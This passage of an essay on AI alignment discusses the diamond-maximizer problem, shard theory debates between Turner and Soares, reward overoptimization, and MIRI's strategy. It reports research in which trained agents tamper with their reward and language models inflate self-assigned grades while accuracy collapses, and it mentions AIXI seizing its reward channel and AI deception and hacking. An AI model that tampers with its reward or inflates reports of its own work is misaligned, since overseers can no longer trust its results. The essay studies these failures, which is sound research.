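The plan also depends heavily on the order of training, since the diamond shard has to form early and then persist. One commenter on the post suspects that early training matters less in very large networks, where each adjustment is tiny. But larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the influence of early training. The commenter also doubts that training would favour the shard that is already succeeding, because each adjustment strengthens everything that would have contributed to the right action.

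One of the open questions Turner lists is a version of the rebinding problem. An agent that has always thought of itself as a robot may discover that it is a program running on many servers, and what "near a diamond" would then mean to it is unclear. If the agent learns its goal, the programmers don't have to write a rebinding rule, but the network still has to carry the goal over to its new view of itself, and nobody knows how it would.

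### Soares's objections

Nate Soares replied to Turner in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). Soares expects training that is only about diamonds to produce an unintelligent robot. He thinks tasks that require real thought would strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered in the comments that chess and mazes do require thought, and agreed that other goals will develop alongside the one about diamonds.

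Soares also expects the agent to pick up goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or closeness to diamonds. Turner asks why these would replace a diamond goal rather than form alongside it. But Turner agrees that the diamond shard may not form properly, and considers this one of the main ways the plan could fail.

Soares and Turner disagree most about what happens when the agent reflects on its values. Soares gives the example of someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After enough thought, the person might keep the unease and give up the mockery. Similarly, an agent's strongest shard during training might not survive reflection. Turner replies that an agent that chooses mainly by the number of diamonds would refuse to adopt a utility function that produced none.

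Turner's reply works if diamonds still dominate the agent's decisions when it starts to reflect, but Soares doubts that they will. Another commenter thinks shards for doing science or gaining power would have an advantage, because they are closely tied to the planning the agent uses to reflect. The agent might experience a shard that makes it approach diamonds as an urge, like the urge people feel to eat ice cream without thinking that doing so is important in itself.

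Other commenters discuss whether human evolution is a reassuring precedent. Evolution gave people separate urges to have sex and protect children instead of a single goal to spread their genes, and most people still have children. But people with more education and income tend to have fewer, often because they spend their time and money on other things they want.

Even if Turner is right about reflection, the agent might not come close to maximizing diamond. Turner expects the agent to divide resources among its shards, so an agent that also wanted to make staples might use one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds. If half the usable matter went into staples, the agent would fail the original test despite making an enormous amount of diamond.

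Soares objects that successfully training an agent to want diamonds would not teach anyone how to aim an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. Turner considers unlimited computing power a distraction because it makes people imagine an agent that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score, and he thinks such agents are basically impossible to align. Whether successful training would refute Yudkowsky's original claim is a separate question.

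### Using the learned concept as a utility function

A simpler proposal keeps the planner that searches every plan and uses training only to supply the concept of diamond. A classifier, a program trained to sort things into categories, would rate the outcome the agent predicts for each plan, and the agent would carry out the plan with the highest rating. These ratings would serve as a utility function, so no one would have to write a definition of diamond.

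But every classifier makes mistakes. Suppose one plan in 10^12 would make a large amount of diamond, and the classifier approves all of these, but one plan in 10^9 would make something else that the classifier misclassifies as diamond. Out of 10^15 plans, it would approve 1,000 that make diamond and a million that don't, so about 999 in every 1,000 approvals would be wrong.

An engineer who used the same classifier to compare ten designs for a diamond press would probably never see it make such a mistake. A hypercomputer that checks every plan would encounter all of the classifier's mistakes. Because it chooses the plan with the highest rating, it would choose a fake if even one scored slightly above the best real diamond.

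*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a rating that is useful until someone searches too hard. A system can produce three outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A single random output has an average quality of 0.74. If the system produces four outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating, the average rises to 0.84, because A correctly gets a higher rating than B. With 20 outputs, the average falls to 0.73, and with 100 it falls to 0.47, because C is very likely to have appeared by then.

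Language models show a similar pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used a fixed model in place of human judges and trained another model on an imperfect copy of its ratings. The fixed model's own rating rose at first, then fell as training continued. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions with an imperfect reward. The reward increased, and the answers became longer and cited more sources, but accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points.

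A classifier's errors are dangerous when they rate a fake above real diamond. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a rating that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. A classifier that added ten tonnes to every estimate of diamond would therefore lead the agent to the same plan as a perfect one.

### Can better classifiers close the gap?

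The error rate of one in 10^9 was an assumption. At one in 10^15, only about one approved plan in 1,000 would be false. Researchers already try to make image classifiers harder to fool by training them on images designed to fool them, a method called adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites some encouraging evidence from earlier experiments, in which images designed to influence classifiers trained this way also influenced people's judgments.

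The error rates are still far too high for an unlimited search. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust classifiers. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best one classified 93.6 percent of ordinary images correctly, but only 75.3 percent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3 percent of its range. On a harder set with 1,000 categories, 30 robust classifiers averaged 46.7 percent accuracy under even smaller changes. They were also less accurate on ordinary images than similar classifiers without adversarial training.

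More training data makes classifiers more robust to adversarial inputs, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images and found that each tenfold increase in data added about the same amount of robustness.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers draw the line between categories where people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust classifiers would put it in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each of the four classifiers tested matched their choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 percent), while the majority choice of other people predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 percent of the time.

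The figure of one half is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the two always disagreed about a picture. Exactly one of them had to match each person's choice, so the average had to be about 50 percent. Seventeen other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time.

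If two classifiers each approved one false plan in 10^9, and their mistakes were independent, combining them would let through only one false plan in 10^18. Nearly every plan that both approved would then make real diamond. But pictures designed to fool some classifiers were also hard for the other 17 to classify, which suggests that classifiers share some of their mistakes.

These tests use photographs, but a diamond classifier could also use X-ray patterns and hardness measurements. On the other hand, the planner could arrange matter in any way, while the attackers in Bunzel's survey could make only small changes to an existing image.

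Turner's answer is to avoid building an agent that searches for high ratings. Someone who values time with friends does not look for a plan that would merely make them believe they were with friends. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds would see that fooling itself into recognizing something else as diamond produces no diamonds, so it would not try to. This protects the agent from fakes it can recognize. If its concept of diamond also covers some easily made material, the agent will see nothing wrong with making that material instead.

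### What language models change

Today's language models can describe the crystal structure of diamond, explain how to distinguish it from moissanite, and often recognize it in a photograph. A programmer can ask one in English whether a described outcome contains diamond, without having to find the concept among unnamed variables. An agent built from a language model also takes instructions as input and often follows them, which partly answers Cohen's question about where to put the sentence "make diamond".

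But knowing what diamond is does not make an agent pursue it. A language model could predict that one plan leads to ten tonnes of diamond and another to none, and choose the second. An agent that follows an instruction to make diamond today might stop when it has better ways to get something else it learned to want in training. Using the model only to judge plans brings back the earlier problem, because a powerful search would select for plans that the model wrongly rates highly.

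Language models also weaken part of Turner's argument about reward. The robot in the story learns to want diamonds before it understands its training. A language model has usually been trained on text about rewards, and about AI systems that seek them, before its reward training begins. Reward training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning.

### Experiments with agents that can tamper

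In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small neural networks to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. The agents received a reward for reaching the goal and a bonus for satisfying three artificial needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The bonus at each step was the decrease in the sum of the squares of the needs. That sum started at 0.75 (3 × 0.5²), and any increase counted against the agent, so the bonus could total at most 0.75 in one attempt.

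Some of the agents could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, agents with the action succeeded in none of their 20 runs, while those without it succeeded in all 20 of theirs.

However, tampering was not the best way to earn reward. In the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for the first task, an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and still reaching the goal, but the trained agents earned only about 0.7. Their choices were close to random, and in some settings they used the tampering action less often than a random agent would. Metoyer concludes that the learning method failed to learn the task, rather than learning to prefer tampering. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, all 20 runs solved the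 task, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did.

This result suggests that an easy source of reward might prevent a diamond shard from forming in the early stages of Turner's plan. Trainers could avoid the problem by keeping that source out of reach or making it harder to exploit. The result is weak evidence about an agent that already wants diamonds, because most of the agents studied never learned to pursue the original goal.

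Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, solved single-digit arithmetic problems and summarized news articles. One group received rewards based on the correct answers. A second group also graded its own work, but the grades did not affect the reward. In a third group, each model's own grade was its reward.

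The difference was largest for summaries. One model in the third group gave itself an average reward of about 0.95, while its summaries scored only about 0.05 for accuracy. With rewards based on the correct answers, both figures were about 0.20. But some of the inflation came from ordinary overconfidence, since grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when the grades did not determine the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they did. Control over the reward did not always ruin the work, either. The other model still solved 75 percent of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades.

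This is a good reason not to let a diamond-making agent decide for itself whether it has made a diamond. An outside check is easy when a trainer puts a stone in a maze, but much harder when the agent works in places nobody can inspect. The experiment does not show that the models wanted reward for its own sake. They had to give a grade in every round, and training could strengthen the habit of giving high grades without producing any wider goal.

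Neither experiment began with an agent that had already learned to pursue something else. A closer test of Turner's claim would be to train an agent to seek one kind of object, teach it how its rewards work, and then make it choose between the object and the reward.

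## What failure with unlimited computing power shows

Even on a hypercomputer, every program described so far either lacks an essential part or could pursue something other than diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think this matters for ordinary computers too. They use unbounded analysis, which is working out what a program would do if it had all the computing power it needed. Yudkowsky's essay *Unbounded analysis* defends the method with the history of computer chess.

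### From Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1830s a showman named Maelzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that sat at a large box and played chess. Edgar Allan Poe went to see it several times and in 1836 argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints his essay, much of which reasons from details he observed. For example, Poe noticed that something stirred beneath the figure's left shoulder about two seconds before the arm moved.

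But Poe also claimed to show that no machine could play chess. Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do algebra, he argued, because each step of a calculation follows inevitably from the one before. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent may do anything, so he concluded that fixed machinery could never produce the moves.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure that would play chess perfectly. The computer lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. No game can last forever, because the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The computer then works backwards. If White can give checkmate on the next move, the position is won for White. If all of Black's moves lead to positions like that, the position before them is won for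 White too. Repeating this step shows whether the current position is won, drawn or lost, and which move to play.

Shannon estimated that the computer would have to check 10^120 games. At a million games a second, that would take about 10^106 years. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is also true.)

Shannon understood that a chess program needs only a fixed procedure for choosing moves, so the rules of chess don't have to determine the next move. A computer can compare two numbers and go to a different instruction depending on which is larger, so one program can take the opponent's move as data and respond differently to each possibility. Yudkowsky thinks the most obvious reason Shannon found the answer more easily than Poe is that Alonzo Church and Turing had worked out a theory of computation in the meantime.

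Poe also noticed that the Turk sometimes lost. He reasoned that a genuine machine would always win, because any principle that let it win one game could be extended to all of them. Shannon called this a non sequitur. Poe would be nearly right if the machine had unlimited computing power, since exhaustive search never loses from a position where it could force at least a draw. But with limited computing power, how well a machine plays depends on how much it can calculate.

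Because no computer could run the perfect program, Shannon also outlined a practical one. It still searches through moves and replies, but it stops after a few moves and estimates the value of each resulting position, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. That win required several more ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice.

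### What follows for an ordinary computer

Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power certainly can't solve it with less. This follows because a hypercomputer can run any program that works on a laptop, so anyone who knew how to solve the problem on a laptop would also know how to solve it on a hypercomputer. Some programs search until their time runs out and would behave differently on a faster machine, but a programmer can limit them to the number of steps they would take on the laptop.

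In the essay MIRI published in 2015 to explain its approach, Soares uses this idea to divide the open problems in AI into two kinds. Problems of the first kind have a known brute-force solution and lack only a practical one. One example is an indestructible box that displays a conversation, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A program could become very good at answering by considering every possible hypothesis about the box, as AIXI does. Practical systems were poor at such questions in 2015, but language models now answer them well. Problems of the second kind, including the diamond problem, don't have a known brute-force solution.

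However, the inference works only if the job stays the same. A program that ran a successful diamond factory from a laptop would do a less demanding job than a diamond maximizer, and moving it to a hypercomputer would not turn it into one. Similarly, Deep Blue beat the world champion without playing perfect chess. Shannon mentions an even more limited machine, built by Torres y Quevedo in 1914, that followed explicit rules to force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Its inventor did not need a method for playing the whole game. So failing to specify a diamond maximizer does not show that people cannot build a machine that makes a great deal of diamond.

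The inference also concerns only what people know now. Poe mistakenly treated the lack of any known way to mechanize chess as proof that it could not be done.

People can also obtain a program without being able to write or explain it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to produce an oscillator, a circuit with a regularly repeating signal. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, a design that an engineer would be unlikely to think of.

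Training might likewise produce a neural network that makes as much diamond as possible. Its trainers would then have a program that a hypercomputer could run, so someone would know an unbounded solution. But the trainers might be just as confused as before about how to find diamond in an unfamiliar model of the world. The inference doesn't require anyone to clear up that confusion first, because the practical solution and the unbounded one could be found at the same time.

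The trainers would still need a reason to trust the network. Bird and Layzell's circuit depended on radio signals from a nearby computer, and tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this if the simulation left out those signals. A network that made diamond in every test could also depend on something its trainers had overlooked. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want designers to understand exactly what problem a system should solve, and why the system they have built should solve it. They accept that practice has often come before theory in other fields, but argue that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes can kill people.

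In the comments on the 2015 essay, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how to build an AI that models the world at several levels of detail. He strongly expected the programmer to explain an algorithm, but also considered the reply "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Today's developers would have to give an answer closer to the second.

### Whether unlimited power is a distraction

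Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the same essay, suggested that abundant computing power might make a problem harder, because designers are tempted to predict the world far into the future, where the possibilities are too numerous and complicated for anyone to define their value. Cannell would start with a small model and a simple goal and extend both together, as children do when they learn. Soares replied that an agent can always leave extra computing power unused.

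Another commenter answered that assuming unlimited computing power could still lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong places. AIXI can describe everything at the lowest level, so researchers ask what happens when that level no longer contains carbon atoms. A machine with limited computing power switches between models as needed and never has a single true one. It builds the detailed models to serve goals it already has in the simpler ones. Its designers need a way to keep the right arrangement of particles in one model linked to "carbon" in another.

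This is a good criticism of how researchers pose the problem, but the limited machine still needs the link. The commenter agrees that somebody has to provide it, and expected ordinary AI research to do so, since no generally intelligent system could work without it. Language models are some evidence for this. They can discuss a ring as jewellery in one sentence and as a crystal lattice in the next, though this doesn't give them a goal about either.

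Limits on computing power can also make a flawed design useful. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three of MIRI's papers. One reviewer expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb, and doubted that the difficulties of perfectly logical agents would affect such systems. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that a rule of thumb that approximates something that doesn't work probably won't work very well either.

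The previous section's example of imperfect ratings is a counterexample, because choosing the best-rated of four outputs worked well even though an unlimited search would fail. Soares's reply is more convincing for a system that becomes steadily more powerful, because its search would become more like the one that fails.

A solution that works with unlimited computing power may also fail with less. One of the papers described a method that eventually assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. A reviewer pointed out that, with limited computing power, the method could be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing power would lead it to correct this. Soares replied that the aim was to fill basic gaps in the theory of reasoning rather than to achieve perfection. That aim is reasonable, but a guarantee that the method will eventually give sensible answers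 does not make a machine safe before then.

### Solutions that leave out the problem

Yudkowsky describes two ways in which unbounded analysis can go wrong. One is that a researcher may assume away the difficult part. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that will keep making diamond. With unlimited computing power, it could exactly simulate everything the successor would ever do, and build it if the result contained enough diamond. But the agent would have to be larger than anything it simulated this way, so each successor would have to be smaller than the last. This solution rules out successors as capable as the agent, which were the reason for studying the problem.

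Yudkowsky's remedy is to state exactly what the solution assumed away and make it a new requirement. Here, an agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing every action it will take. Researchers then considered agents that try to prove general facts about their successors, still with unlimited time to search for proofs. Even then, they did not know how to build a satisfactory agent, so this version of the problem kept at least part of the difficulty. They worked on it entirely on paper for about nine years.

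The other mistake is to hide the difficulty in an undefined term. Take the agent that wrongly expects to make 1,001 tonnes of diamond if it drops an anvil on its own computer. A researcher might "fix" its calculation like this:

value of an action = diamond expected if the agent stays intact + R

Here R, the residual, is the effect of any damage to the agent. Dropping the anvil would leave no diamond, so R should be −1,001. But the formula has no rule for calculating R, and the researcher got −1,001 from their own knowledge of what anvils do to computers. Mennen's formula would have the same flaw if someone offered it as a finished diamond maximizer, because nobody can say how to calculate its U, the diamond count.

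Yudkowsky warns that in both cases the paper is suspiciously easy to write. That ease is a useful hint but a poor test, since some correct solutions are also easy to write. A better test is to ask what a programmer would type for each symbol.

### Code that nobody can run

Computer scientists often distrust this kind of work because nobody can run the code. Running a program can expose mistakes that might go unnoticed in a design on paper.

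Yudkowsky replies with a story about a programmer whose chess program is supposed to choose moves by their "ideal goodness". The programmer writes the code that accepts moves and displays the board, and uses random numbers for goodness until there is time to write the real module. The programmer then sits down to write it and has no idea what to write. Trying to write the module is enough to reveal the gap, without running the program and seeing it fail, so someone who tried to write it on a whiteboard would have found the gap sooner.

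This answer works well for missing parts, and most of the failed diamond maximizers are missing a part. It doesn't help much with mistakes in the parts that exist. The published definition of diamond once required three neighbouring atoms instead of four, and it looked complete. One of the Open Philanthropy reviewers found several problems in a proof that a MIRI paper's main result depended on, but suspected that the result could be saved. MIRI later published clarifications. Soares agrees that writing an idea as code helps to check it and reveals difficulties that are hard to see on paper.

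A computer can check a proof about a program even if no computer could run the program. Another reviewed paper used HOL, a system for writing and checking proofs, to implement a method for reasoning about self-modifying programs. But a proof checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions, so it would accept a correct proof that an agent maximizes the number of carbon atoms with three neighbours, even though carbon atoms in diamond have four.

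A complete specification makes arguments easier to settle. Hutter had defined AIXI exactly, so when critics argued that it would seize its reward channel, nobody could reply that they had misunderstood the design. Defenders of a vaguer proposal can change it a little after every objection.

Yudkowsky's other reason for working on paper was that AI systems at the time could not naturally display the behaviour in question. According to a reader's note on the essay, he was describing the systems of a decade ago. Researchers can now watch trained agents tamper with their own rewards, so this reason is much weaker.

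### From diamonds to human values

Researchers care about diamonds because of what the problem might reveal about AI systems with more important goals. Yudkowsky writes that we can't work out how to make lots of diamond with unlimited computing power, "never mind creating value" with a limited amount. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody knows how to write a program that maximizes diamond, even for a hypercomputer.
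2. Anyone who could write a program that promotes human values could also write one that maximizes diamond.
3. So nobody knows how to write a program that promotes human values, for a hypercomputer or for anything smaller.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. An agent that promotes human welfare has to find people in its model of the world, and keep track of them if physics turns out to be different from what it expected. If it can do that for people, it should be able to do it for carbon atoms, which are much simpler. The programmer could then replace the part of the program that scores welfare with one that counts diamond. If this is right, the complexity of human values cannot be the only obstacle to alignment, because we still can't specify a goal that lacks that complexity.

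But a programmer can replace the goal only if the program has a separate part that contains it. Cannell thought the simplest solution would probably involve uploading (copying a human brain into a computer). The copy would have human values without anyone having to define them or find people in a model. Nobody could easily turn it into a diamond maximizer, because someone with ordinary human values would refuse to take people apart for their carbon. Leake's group, Orthogonal, even considers diamonds the harder goal. The second step therefore holds for designs that can take any goal, including most of those in the earlier sections, but not for every way of building a good AI.

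Christiano doubts that diamonds are much easier to specify than what we really care about. This is compatible with the argument, which needs only that diamonds are no harder, but it undermines the idea of diamonds as a stepping stone. Cannell gives a reason to share this doubt. Cannell thinks "diamond" is a pattern in a human mind and depends on everything else that mind knows. A programmer would have to transfer a large part of this knowledge to the machine, and after so much work might as well give it a better goal. This seems too pessimistic about a substance that chemists can define in a sentence, but it is fair if that sentence has to make sense in any model a machine might invent.

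Another doubt is that much of the difficulty may come from maximizing, which is why Turner chose an easier target. Human values may not require maximizing. An agent that turned only half the reachable matter into diamond would fail as a diamond maximizer, but few people would call an AI a failure if it used half of that matter to give people excellent lives and left the rest alone. On this view, diamonds are a simpler goal with a much stricter standard for success, and a designer could fall short of that standard and still build something good.

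The danger is what the agent does with the other half. Soares and Fallenstein point out that more resources help with nearly any goal, so an agent with some good goals and some strange ones has reason to take what people need. A lower standard for success helps only if the agent's other goals leave people what they need.

Finally, useful systems may not need to maximize anything. Another objection from the 2016 reviews was that people might build AI tools that aren't agents. A language model can help an engineer design a better diamond press without having any goal about diamonds, and the engineer decides whether to build it. Soares doubted that the distinction between tools and agents mattered much to whether the research was useful, but put off explaining why. The objection is strong where a person can check each result, but weaker for a system that runs a factory for years without supervision,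 since that system must recognize for itself whether it is doing what its owners want.

Designers could also aim for an AI that lets people correct it, which MIRI calls corrigible, so that its goal would not need to be exactly right the first time. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that even the problem of building an off switch had no known solution with unlimited computing power. Stuart Armstrong had proposed making an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch, but this "completely failed to work". Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as progress, because people could now see a definite problem where they had previously only joked about the danger of holding the switch.

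### How MIRI and its critics see the research now

In 2016, Soares and the reviewers agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI systems reasoned. Soares thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding and about whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first.

MIRI no longer expects the research to succeed in time. Its *Research* page, as of November 2026, says that MIRI changed its strategy in 2024 because alignment research, there and elsewhere, had gone too slowly. MIRI now concentrates on persuading policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and alignment is a fairly small part of its work. Its Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of ideal agents, became independent around the time of MIRI's June newsletter (2024). The change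 of strategy reflects a judgement about speed and doesn't imply that MIRI now thinks it was studying the wrong problems.

When MIRI (2025) appealed for donations, a commenter asked which of its past projects had succeeded and how it could tell. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Influencing later discussion is an achievement, though a smaller one than solving the problems. Sabien also said that a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

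A commenter named Yarrow objected that MIRI had never updated its argument to reflect how people now build AI. Yarrow quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier writes that Yudkowsky once imagined hand-coded AI, and that the book draws the same conclusions about trained neural networks. Collier adds that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. If that matters, human values might be easier to train into an AI than a desire for diamond, since people have written far more about kindness than about maximizing diamond.

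Sabien replied that the type of AI was never crucial to the argument. According to Sabien, Yudkowsky holds that any system powerful enough to end all wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe. Training makes this worse because developers no longer understand the parts of what they build. Sabien also called Collier's point about human writing badly wrong and referred readers to the book's supplementary material.

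Sabien has a point about the diamond problem. Any program that maximizes diamond would solve it, so it never depended on the belief that people would write AI by hand. But the problem tests what people can specify, while Collier asks what training will produce. Another commenter similarly asked MIRI to base its predictions on how actual AI systems work. Sabien answered that some of MIRI's long-standing predictions, including deception and hacking by AI systems, were already coming true. Such behaviour is evidence about trained systems, and it would be just as worrying without the diamond problem.
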